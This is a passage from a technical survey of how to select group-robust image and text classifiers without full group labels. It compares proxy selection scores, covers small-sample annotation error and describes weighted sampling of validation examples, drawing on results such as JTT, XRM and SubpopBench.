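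*Rank2Replace* (2026) is more careful. It uses the same search space in every experiment with a given method, trains all candidates in a comparison with the same seeds, and doesn't use test results for selection. Its selection score is balanced accuracy plus macro F1, the mean F1 over the classes. This score needs no group labels, but including macro F1 is risky. When Yang and colleagues used macro F1 alone to decide when to stop training on CelebA, they lost 14.3 points, compared with 4.4 when they used balanced accuracy.

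### Contrasts that change only the selection score

Ghaznavi and colleagues ran EVaLS, which refits the last layer on high-loss and low-loss examples, with true validation groups and with groups inferred by EIIL. They kept the training procedure the same, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons. The table gives worst-group test accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations. The last column gives the approximate difference in worst-group validation accuracy between the best and worst settings in the search.

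| Dataset | Settings searched | True groups | Inferred groups | Best setting minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 89.4 ± 0.3% | 88.4 ± 3.1% | 10 points |
| CelebA | 126 | 84.6 ± 1.6% | 85.3 ± 0.4% | 16 points |
| UrbanCars | 60 | 83.5 ± 1.7% | 82.1 ± 0.9% | 25 points |

Selecting models with inferred groups instead of true groups loses 1.0 and 1.4 points on two datasets and gains 0.7 on the third. With three runs each, all of these differences are within about 1.3 standard errors of zero. The results are therefore consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of 3 points. On UrbanCars, the "true" validation groups cover only one of the two spurious attributes, so selecting with them is a weaker benchmark there.

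The last column shows that even the worst setting on Waterbirds was only 10 points behind the best. Ghaznavi and colleagues report that many settings were close to optimal on most datasets, so a random choice would probably have done fairly well. The contrast shows that EIIL's groups are good enough for tuning EVaLS, which is an easier task than choosing between EVaLS and ERM.

The ERM results in the XRM experiments cover more datasets. Pezeshki and colleagues tried ten hyperparameter combinations, chose the combination and stopping point by accuracy on the worst validation group, and repeated the chosen configuration ten times. When there were no group labels, they used the classes as groups, which amounts to selecting by worst-class accuracy.

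| Dataset | Classes | Human groups | XRM's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 ± 0.9% | 66.4 ± 0.9% | 66.4 ± 0.9% |
| CelebA | 54.3 ± 2.7% | 55.1 ± 1.8% | 58.6 ± 3.8% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 ± 2.0% | 72.0 ± 1.2% | 69.1 ± 1.9% |
| CivilComments | 67.2 ± 1.3% | 74.0 ± 0.5% | 64.7 ± 9.8% |
| ColorMNIST | 10.0 ± 0.0% | 10.1 ± 0.3% | 11.3 ± 0.9% |
| MetaShift | 64.2 ± 1.0% | 69.8 ± 3.3% | 71.7 ± 2.1% |
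| ImageNetBG | 78.4 ± 1.2% | 78.4 ± 1.3% | 79.0 ± 0.8% |
| **Average** | **58.3%** | **60.8%** | **60.1%** |

On average, XRM's groups recover about 70 per cent of the gain from human annotations. CivilComments is the exception, as described earlier, and its results also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Since even human groups reached only 74.0 per cent, this spread probably reflects a few runs far below the mean, and someone who trains only once could get one of them.

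None of the 21 averages in the table reaches 80 per cent, so a hit rate with that threshold would be of little use for comparing the three rules. The Waterbirds results are identical in every column, which suggests that all three rules chose the same configuration. The experiment tests how the rules choose among ERM models, most of which are not robust, so it cannot show whether the rules would find a robust model if the pool contained one.

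The largest set of usable comparisons is in an appendix of SubpopBench, where Yang and colleagues varied the network and its pretraining. They tested eleven image networks on CheXpert, NICO++ and Waterbirds, and five text networks on CivilComments. For each network, they selected a model once by worst-group validation accuracy and once by worst-class validation accuracy. ERM and JTT use no attributes in training, so for each method, differences between the two results should come from selection. Together, the two methods give 76 pairs of results.

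The two rules give the same worst-group test accuracy in 47 of the 76 pairs, probably because they chose the same model. Worst-class selection gives a lower accuracy in 15 pairs and a higher one in 14, and its mean loss is only 0.3 points. But it loses more than 5 points in nine pairs. Three of these are among the ten pairs on CivilComments, including JTT with DistilBERT, a small language model, where accuracy falls from 66.2 to 55.1 per cent. The largest loss, 13.9 points, is for an ERM model on Waterbirds.

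Worst-class selection has its largest gain, 15 points, on NICO++. That dataset's validation set has 25 images for each of 360 combinations of class and attribute, so the lowest group accuracy is mostly noise. Such gains offset real losses on other datasets, so the mean loss of 0.3 points looks more reassuring than it should.

Garg and colleagues instead measured the rank correlation between their proxy and true worst-group test accuracy across the epochs of each training run. Their proxy is the lowest validation accuracy on any branch of their classification tree. Over five seeds, the mean Spearman coefficient was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on coloured digits, 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.71 on skin-lesion photographs and 0.43 on U-MNIST. Checkpoints from a single run are easy to rank, because a network that is still learning tends to improve on every measure at once.

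Despite the low correlation on U-MNIST, the selected models averaged 93.7 per cent accuracy on the worst group, close to the 94.4 per cent from always stopping at the tree's second level. ERM already does well on this dataset, so the first stage makes few mistakes on the minority digit and the branches separate it poorly.

The branch score is also a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy. At the tree's second level on CelebA, the score was 70.2 per cent, while true worst-group test accuracy was 86.1 per cent. On the coloured digits, the score was 79.2 per cent and the true figure was 72.3 per cent. A user could rank checkpoints by the score but could not use it to confirm that a model reaches 80 per cent.

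### JTT at 81 per cent and at 48 per cent

Two well-known results for JTT on CelebA seem to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 81.1 per cent after tuning with group labels, while SubpopBench lists 48.3 per cent with worst-class selection. Yet Yang and colleagues report an average drop of less than 2 points without validation attributes.

On Waterbirds, JTT scored 86.7 per cent in the original paper and 71.2 in the benchmark. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues selected JTT's settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, and it still reached only 72.0. Selection therefore explains 0.8 points of the 15.5-point gap. The other 14.7 come from differences in training and search, because the benchmark's pool contained no JTT configuration as good as the original.

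The benchmark tried 16 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and JTT's two extra hyperparameters. Its list of search ranges has none for the penalty on large weights, which the original JTT search did vary. That setting can matter a great deal, as it did for GroupDRO on CelebA.

The first stage may also have been too long on CelebA. It ran for 20 to 80 per cent of the 30,000 training steps, which is more than two epochs even with the smallest batches. Garg and colleagues, who use a first stage for the same purpose, stop theirs after one epoch on this dataset.

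On CelebA, however, the selection score is probably also at fault. The chosen JTT model had an average accuracy of 95.9 per cent, close to the 95.6 per cent of Liu and colleagues' ERM model, which had a worst-group accuracy of 47.2 per cent. JTT seems to have effectively reverted to ERM. It is unclear whether selecting by worst-class accuracy would have favoured the original JTT model if it had been in the pool.

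The published figures are enough to estimate this. With 95.9 per cent average accuracy, the benchmark's model makes about 818 mistakes on the 19,962 test faces. Its F1 on the blond class is 85.2 per cent. If $TP$ is the number of blond faces it classifies correctly, then

$$0.852=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+818},\qquad\text{so}\qquad TP\approx 2{,}355.$$

That is about 88.5 per cent of the 2,660 blond faces, and accuracy on non-blond faces is about 97 per cent. Worst-class accuracy is therefore about 88.5 per cent, give or take a point for rounding. The original JTT model had an average accuracy of 88.0 per cent. Its worst-class accuracy is at most that, because an average cannot be lower than its smallest component.

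| JTT model on CelebA | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubpopBench | 95.9% | about 88.5% | 48.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 88.0% | at most 88.0% | 81.1% |

The two models have nearly the same worst-class accuracy, and if anything the one that is 33 points worse scores slightly higher on it. A wider search would not reliably have fixed this, but a different class score might have, since Li and colleagues reached 75.4 per cent with their own JTT runs when they selected by class gap.

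The benchmark's average loss can be small even with a failure this large, because it averages 204 entries (17 methods on 12 datasets). A 33-point loss in one entry raises the average by only 0.16 points. Mixup and LISA, two methods that train on blends of examples, also have identical results on all twelve datasets when attributes are unknown, so the average counts the same results twice. A user who plans to tune JTT on CelebA needs the figure for that combination rather than the benchmark average.

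### Validation sets that reveal the groups

SubpopBench shows how much the evenly split Waterbirds validation set can help. When attributes are unknown, its version of last-layer retraining balances the held-out data by class. On Waterbirds, this also balances the groups, because each class is already split evenly between land and water backgrounds.

Last-layer retraining reached 89.0 per cent on Waterbirds this way, compared with 69.1 for ERM and 77.5 for the next best methods. On CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training data, it reached 73.7 per cent, slightly below the 74.1 per cent achieved by sampling the two classes equally often in training.

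Experiments with different networks show the same pattern. Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds averaged 85.3 per cent with group labels and 85.4 per cent without them across eleven image networks. On CivilComments, it averaged 65.1 per cent with labels and 60.0 per cent without them across five text networks. Group labels appear to make no difference on Waterbirds because the composition of the validation set already provides the information they would add.

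Any method benefits if it uses the set for training or selection. EVaLS uses it for both, so its CelebA result is better evidence than its Waterbirds result for someone with ordinary data.

Researchers could remove the advantage by discarding validation images until each class has the same background shares as in training. That would leave about 25 of the 466 landbirds on water and 7 of the 133 waterbirds on land. With 7 images, one mistake changes the measured accuracy on that group by 14 points, so a fair test on Waterbirds needs a larger validation set than the standard one. Giving the minority images less weight keeps all of them and corrects the average, but the selector still has far more minority images than an ordinary sample contains.

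Other datasets have the same flaw. In Garg and colleagues' coloured digits, colour and class are unrelated in the validation set. A classifier that used only colour would get about 20 per cent of those images right, so ordinary accuracy would be enough to reject it. The correlation of 0.90 on this dataset is therefore weak evidence for the branch score. The correlation of 0.92 on CelebA is stronger evidence because that validation set doesn't have this flaw.

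Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on images that each join a digit to a picture of clothing or a vehicle. The digit matches the class 99 per cent of the time in training and 50 per cent in validation. Their ColorMNIST test was stricter, because the validation data kept the training correlations. They note that the dataset's creators had used the test environment for model selection.

### Measured results for each proxy

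The next table compares results where only the selection score changed, as far as the published figures allow. Regret is the worst-group test accuracy lost relative to selection with annotated validation groups, averaged over the cases in each experiment. The fourth column counts the cases in which this loss was at most 5 points. A dash marks a missing value. The table omits SubpopBench's regrets for stopping points because they use an oracle with test labels.

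| Proxy | Experiment | Mean regret (points) | Loss of 5 points or less | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Liu and colleagues, three methods on two datasets | 32.3 | 0 of 6 | — |
| Average accuracy | Arefin and colleagues, stopping point on three datasets | 3.8 | 2 of 3 | — |
| Average accuracy, training shares | Bai and colleagues, seven set-ups on UrbanCars | 12.7 | 2 of 7 | — |
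| Worst-class accuracy | Yang and colleagues, ERM and JTT with 16 networks | 0.3 | 67 of 76 | — |
| Worst-class accuracy | Pezeshki and colleagues, ERM on seven datasets | 2.5 | 5 of 7 | — |
| Class gap | Li and colleagues, BAM and JTT on four datasets | 1.1 | 8 of 8 | — |
| Worst cell, ERM network's mistakes | Ghaznavi and colleagues, EVaLS on three datasets | 15.9 | 1 of 3 | — |
| Worst cell, random last layer's mistakes | Ghaznavi and colleagues, same | 2.8 | 2 of 3 | — |
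| Worst cell, EIIL | Ghaznavi and colleagues, same | 0.6 | 3 of 3 | — |
| Worst cell, XRM | Pezeshki and colleagues, ERM on seven datasets | 0.7 | 6 of 7 | — |
| Mean cell, linear probe (uLA) | Tsirigotis and colleagues, corrupted CIFAR-10 | — | — | 0.82 (Pearson, with mean group accuracy) |
| Worst concept group | Arefin and colleagues, stopping point on three datasets | 2.0 | 2 of 3 | — |
| Lowest branch accuracy | Garg and colleagues, checkpoints on five datasets | — | — | 0.43 to 0.92 (Spearman) |
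| Worst cluster | Sohoni and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | — | — | — |
| Mean loss over the worst examples | — | — | — | — |
| Confidence, disagreement or consistency | — | — | — | — |

Most rows come from different pools, so their order is not a ranking. For example, worst-class accuracy has a lower mean regret than EIIL's groups, but many of its 76 cases come from datasets with little spurious correlation, and in most of them the choice of score made no difference.

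Three experiments allow a direct comparison because each compared several proxies on the same kind of pool: EVaLS with three ways of dividing the data, ERM with classes or XRM's groups, and CoBalT with two stopping rules that need no group labels. None of their pools mixed ordinary ERM models with models from several robust methods, although a user who has tried a range of methods must choose from such a mix.

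## Checking the choice with a small number of group labels

After using a proxy to narrow a mixed pool of models to a shortlist, a user can check the result by annotating some validation examples with the spurious attribute. A few dozen labels can be enough to detect a badly biased model, but not to distinguish models of similar robustness. How useful the labels are also depends on which examples the user annotates and how they use the labels.

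### The error in a small sample

If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the user labels $n$ members of the group at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 40 minority examples and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will usually fall between 68 and 92 per cent. The user would need 160 examples to halve the standard error.

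Whether 40 images are enough depends on how far apart the candidates' accuracies are. Models A and B from the Waterbirds example have accuracies of 60 and 88 per cent on waterbirds on land. If the models make their mistakes independently, a test on 40 such images would rank them in the wrong order well under 1 per cent of the time. With accuracies of 80 and 88 per cent, the order would be wrong about one time in six.

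Measured worst-group accuracy also has two opposing biases. The lowest of several noisy group accuracies tends to be too low, because it often comes from the group with the unluckiest sample. Choosing the candidate with the best score then biases the result upward, because chance has usually raised the winning score. The table shows the winning candidate's average score when every candidate has a true worst-group accuracy of 80 per cent, the user labels 40 examples per group, and all mistakes are independent.

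| Candidates compared | Groups with 80% accuracy | Average measured worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 73.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 85.2% |
| 16 | 1 | 90.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 81.1% |

In the rows with one such group, the other groups are accurate enough that none of them ever has the lowest accuracy. The last figure is nearly right only because the two biases happen to cancel.

Real candidates share many mistakes, which reduces the bias from picking a winner. A shorter list of candidates also reduces this bias, which is a good reason to narrow the list with the proxy before annotating any examples. An unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy on a particular group requires labelled examples that were not used to choose it.

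### When a steadier score does better

With very few labels, worst-group accuracy can be so noisy that selecting by a biased but less noisy score gives better models. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) demonstrates this on simulated data with known groups. Its algorithm builds a predictor as a list of rules, each for one group. It repeatedly looks for a group on which another available predictor does clearly better than the current list, then adds a rule for that group to the front. Making many comparisons on the same data can cause overfitting, so the algorithm adds random noise to each one. The required improvement and the amount of noise are hyperparameters.

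Zhang and colleagues designed the groups so that the settings with the lowest overall loss did not have the lowest worst-group loss. They then tuned this algorithm and related ones by each of these losses, over 20 runs. With 26,000 training points, tuning by either loss improved that loss. With 260 points, tuning by worst-group loss became unreliable, and for Sleeping Expert, an algorithm that makes randomised predictions, it produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning by overall loss did. Zhang and colleagues advise tuning for the target metric when validation data are plentiful, and say that overall loss is often more reliable when data are scarce.

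That advice applies only partly to classifiers with spurious attributes. Overall loss is the better guide when noise in the worst-group score is a bigger problem than the mismatch between the two targets. With a strong spurious attribute, the mismatch can be much larger than the noise. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, tuning for average accuracy lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy by at least 24 points, four times the standard error for 40 minority examples. A user with too few labels to measure worst-group accuracy will therefore usually do better with a proxy suited to the data than with average accuracy.

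### Three uses for the same labels

**Selecting a model** is the simplest use of a small number of group labels. When Liu and colleagues cut the annotated validation set to a tenth of its size, JTT's worst-group accuracy barely changed. At a twentieth, it fell from 86.7 to 76.0 per cent on Waterbirds but did not fall on CelebA. (The table's caption places the drop on CelebA, but its figures show it on Waterbirds.) A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images, of which about seven show waterbirds on land.

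SELF (selective last-layer finetuning), from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, seems to need even fewer labels. It finetunes the last layer of an ERM network on the 20, 100 or 500 held-out examples where the network's predictions differ most from those of an earlier checkpoint. It uses group labels only to choose among 27 combinations of settings. SELF reportedly remained robust with 1 per cent of the validation annotations, which is 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. It also kept more of its accuracy than last-layer retraining did with equally few group labels.

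Samples this small could hardly have measured worst-group accuracy. Six random images from the Waterbirds validation set have about a 50 per cent chance of including no waterbirds on land, and 99 random CelebA faces have a 40 per cent chance of including no blond men. The selection probably worked because most of the 27 combinations were good. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on class-balanced data with fixed settings reached 92.6 per cent worst-group accuracy, close to the 93.0 per cent that SELF reached with all the annotations. Six labels would be far too few to choose from a pool that also contained ordinary ERM models.

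**Training a group predictor** extends a few labels to the whole training set. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA; Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict the spurious attribute, using the annotated examples and the network's own confident predictions on other examples as training data. Most confident predictions are for large groups, so SSA sets a separate confidence threshold for each group so that all groups contribute about equally. It then trains a GroupDRO model on the predicted groups and uses the annotated examples again for tuning.

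Nam and colleagues compared SSA with the JTT results from smaller validation sets. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Share of validation set annotated | JTT, Waterbirds | SSA, Waterbirds | JTT, CelebA | SSA, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 82.2% | 86.7% |

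SSA scores higher in every row, although the two methods also differ in how they train the final model. At 5 per cent, SSA's CelebA labels included only eight blond men. Its predictor still identified 76 per cent of blond men as men, compared with 68 per cent with a single threshold for all groups.

*BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) trains a similar predictor on equal numbers from each group and gives it the class label as an extra input. With 32 labelled examples per group for training and another 32 for validation, GroupDRO on the predicted groups reached 89.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.8 on CelebA. With true group labels for the whole training set, it reached 90.9 and 89.3. The method uses only 256 labels across four groups, but someone annotating random CelebA faces would have to label about 7,500 to find 64 blond men.

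The predicted groups do not have to be very accurate. When the task was to distinguish animals from vehicles, the BARACK predictor was only 68 per cent accurate on its worst group, yet the final model's worst-group accuracy was 94.5 per cent. Randomly changing true group labels at the same error rates gave similar results in most settings, which suggests the predictor's errors were mostly harmless because they were close to random.

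*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) trains the group predictor and the classifier together. The lower-level problem fits the classifier's last layer with GroupDRO, using the predicted group probabilities. The upper-level problem adjusts the predictor, the network's features and the strength of GroupDRO's reweighting to reduce worst-group loss on annotated validation examples. The predictor therefore learns groups that help the classifier, even if they differ from the true ones.

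The method used 5 per cent of the validation labels on coloured digits, 15 per cent on CelebA and 3 per cent on CivilComments, split between the predictor and tuning. Its worst-group accuracy was 71.7 per cent on coloured digits, 76.7 on CelebA and 68.2 on CivilComments, compared with 70.0, 58.6 and 27.4 for SSA. Learning the reweighting strength instead of fixing it added only 0.7, 3.4 and 0.2 points. These tests also changed the minority group. On CelebA, for example, the blond men wore glasses only in the test images. Shen and colleagues did not test ordinary changes in group proportions, where they say existing methods already perform similarly. The large advantage over SSA may therefore not carry over to the usual benchmarks.

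Last-layer retraining fits the classifier directly to the labelled examples, so it needs more of them from the minority. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* describes an experiment that varied the number of minority examples while keeping the total fixed. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 72.0 per cent with about 12 blond men, 78.2 with 23, 83.7 with 46 and 88.7 with 92, compared with 44.1 for ERM. On Waterbirds, retraining with fewer than ten examples from the worst groups gave 53 to 63 per cent, worse than ERM's 72.4.

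With only about ten minority examples, a group predictor looks like the best way to use labels for training, though the evidence comes from separate studies. This approach requires training a new model, while selection can use the existing shortlist. Anyone who uses labels for training should hold some back to check whether the new model beats the existing candidates.

### Checking the inferred groups themselves

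A user can also check a proxy's inferred groups directly against group labels. The user compares each set of inferred groups with annotated validation examples, keeps the one that matches best, and trains final models only on that one. Joshi and colleagues found that model selection then takes about 100 times less compute than the usual approach, which is to train a final model for each set of inferred groups, often with several settings, and measure its worst-group accuracy.

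The same comparison can test groups that will be used only for model selection. Suppose EIIL has divided CelebA's blond validation faces into two cells, and the user labels 100 random faces from each. If one sample contains 18 men and the other 2, the difference is about four standard errors, so the cells separate men from women to a useful degree. If the samples contain 7 and 5, there is no evidence that the cells add any information beyond the class labels.

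The BARACK results show that closely matching the true groups is only an intermediate goal. A small difference in quality between two groupings may not affect the final model, so direct scoring is best used to discard poor groupings.

### Choosing which examples to annotate

Random annotation puts most labels on large groups, where they are least useful. Shen and colleagues prove a bound on worst-group loss that depends on the sizes of the smallest training and validation groups, not on the total number of examples. Class labels already make minority examples easier to find. In a validation set with the same group proportions as the Waterbirds training set, an annotator would need to check about 3,400 random images to find 40 waterbirds on land, but only about 800 if they looked just at waterbirds.

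The shortlisted models' predictions can narrow the search further:

1. Keep two or three candidates that the proxy ranks highly, and add an ERM model for contrast.
2. Look at images on which the candidates disagree, and decide which attribute to annotate.
3. Within each class, separate the images that every candidate gets right, those that every candidate gets wrong, and those on which some are right and some are wrong.
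4. Annotate all the images in the last two sets, or a random sample if there are too many. Also annotate a random sample of the images that every candidate gets right.
5. Record the probability with which each image entered the sample, and use it to weight the results.

Suppose a validation set contains 2,320 waterbirds and the shortlist is models A and B. The user knows from the class labels which model is right on each image, but doesn't know the image's background.

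| Result | On land | On water | Share annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 70 | 2,080 | 1 in 10 |
| Only B right | 36 | 10 | all |
| Only A right | 2 | 98 | all |
| Both models wrong | 12 | 12 | all |

The models disagree on 146 images. Annotating these is enough to show which model is better on each background, because images that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between them. B gets 34 more land images right than A, and A gets 88 more water images right than B.

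However, the 146 images would give a very misleading estimate of accuracy, because sampling by disagreement leaves out the images that both models get right and those that both get wrong. On the 38 that show land, A's accuracy is 5 per cent and B's is 95 per cent, while their true accuracies are 60 and 88 per cent.

To correct this, the user gives each annotated image a weight $w_i=1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability that it was chosen for annotation. The estimated accuracy on group $g$ is

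$$\hat A_g(f)=\frac{\sum_{i\in g} w_i\,\mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i]}{\sum_{i\in g} w_i},$$

where the sums cover the annotated images in the group. In the example, the user annotates 215 of the 2,150 images that both models get right. About seven will show land, and each counts ten times. B's estimated accuracy is then $(70+36)/120$, or 88 per cent, and A's is $(70+2)/120$, or 60 per cent. Without weights, the same annotations would give 75 and 16 per cent.

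Chance typically shifts the count of seven images by about 2.5, which puts B's estimate between about 85 and 90 per cent and A's between about 49 and 67 per cent. The procedure uses 385 labels. If those labels went to randomly chosen waterbirds instead, about 20 of the birds would be on land, and the standard errors would be about 7 percentage points for B and 11 for A.

Weighting cannot correct for images that had no chance of being selected, so the sample must include some that both models get right. Very low sampling rates are also risky, because at 1 in 100 a single waterbird on land would count as a hundred.

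Disagreement is also not always good at finding minority examples. In the SELF experiments, selecting examples on which the ERM network and its earlier checkpoint disagreed raised the worst group's share from 7 to 24 per cent on CivilComments, but only from 1 to 2 per cent on CelebA. Choosing the examples with the highest ERM loss raised the CelebA share to 25 per cent, so it is worth also labelling the images that every candidate gets wrong. A simplified linear analysis in the same paper suggests one reason for the difference. Two models disagree more on minority than on majority examples, and this gap is proportional to the difference in the weight they give the spurious feature. If every shortlisted model relies on the feature equally, their disagreements may do little to identify minority examples, and the ERM model added for contrast will help only if it relies on the feature more or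 less than they do.
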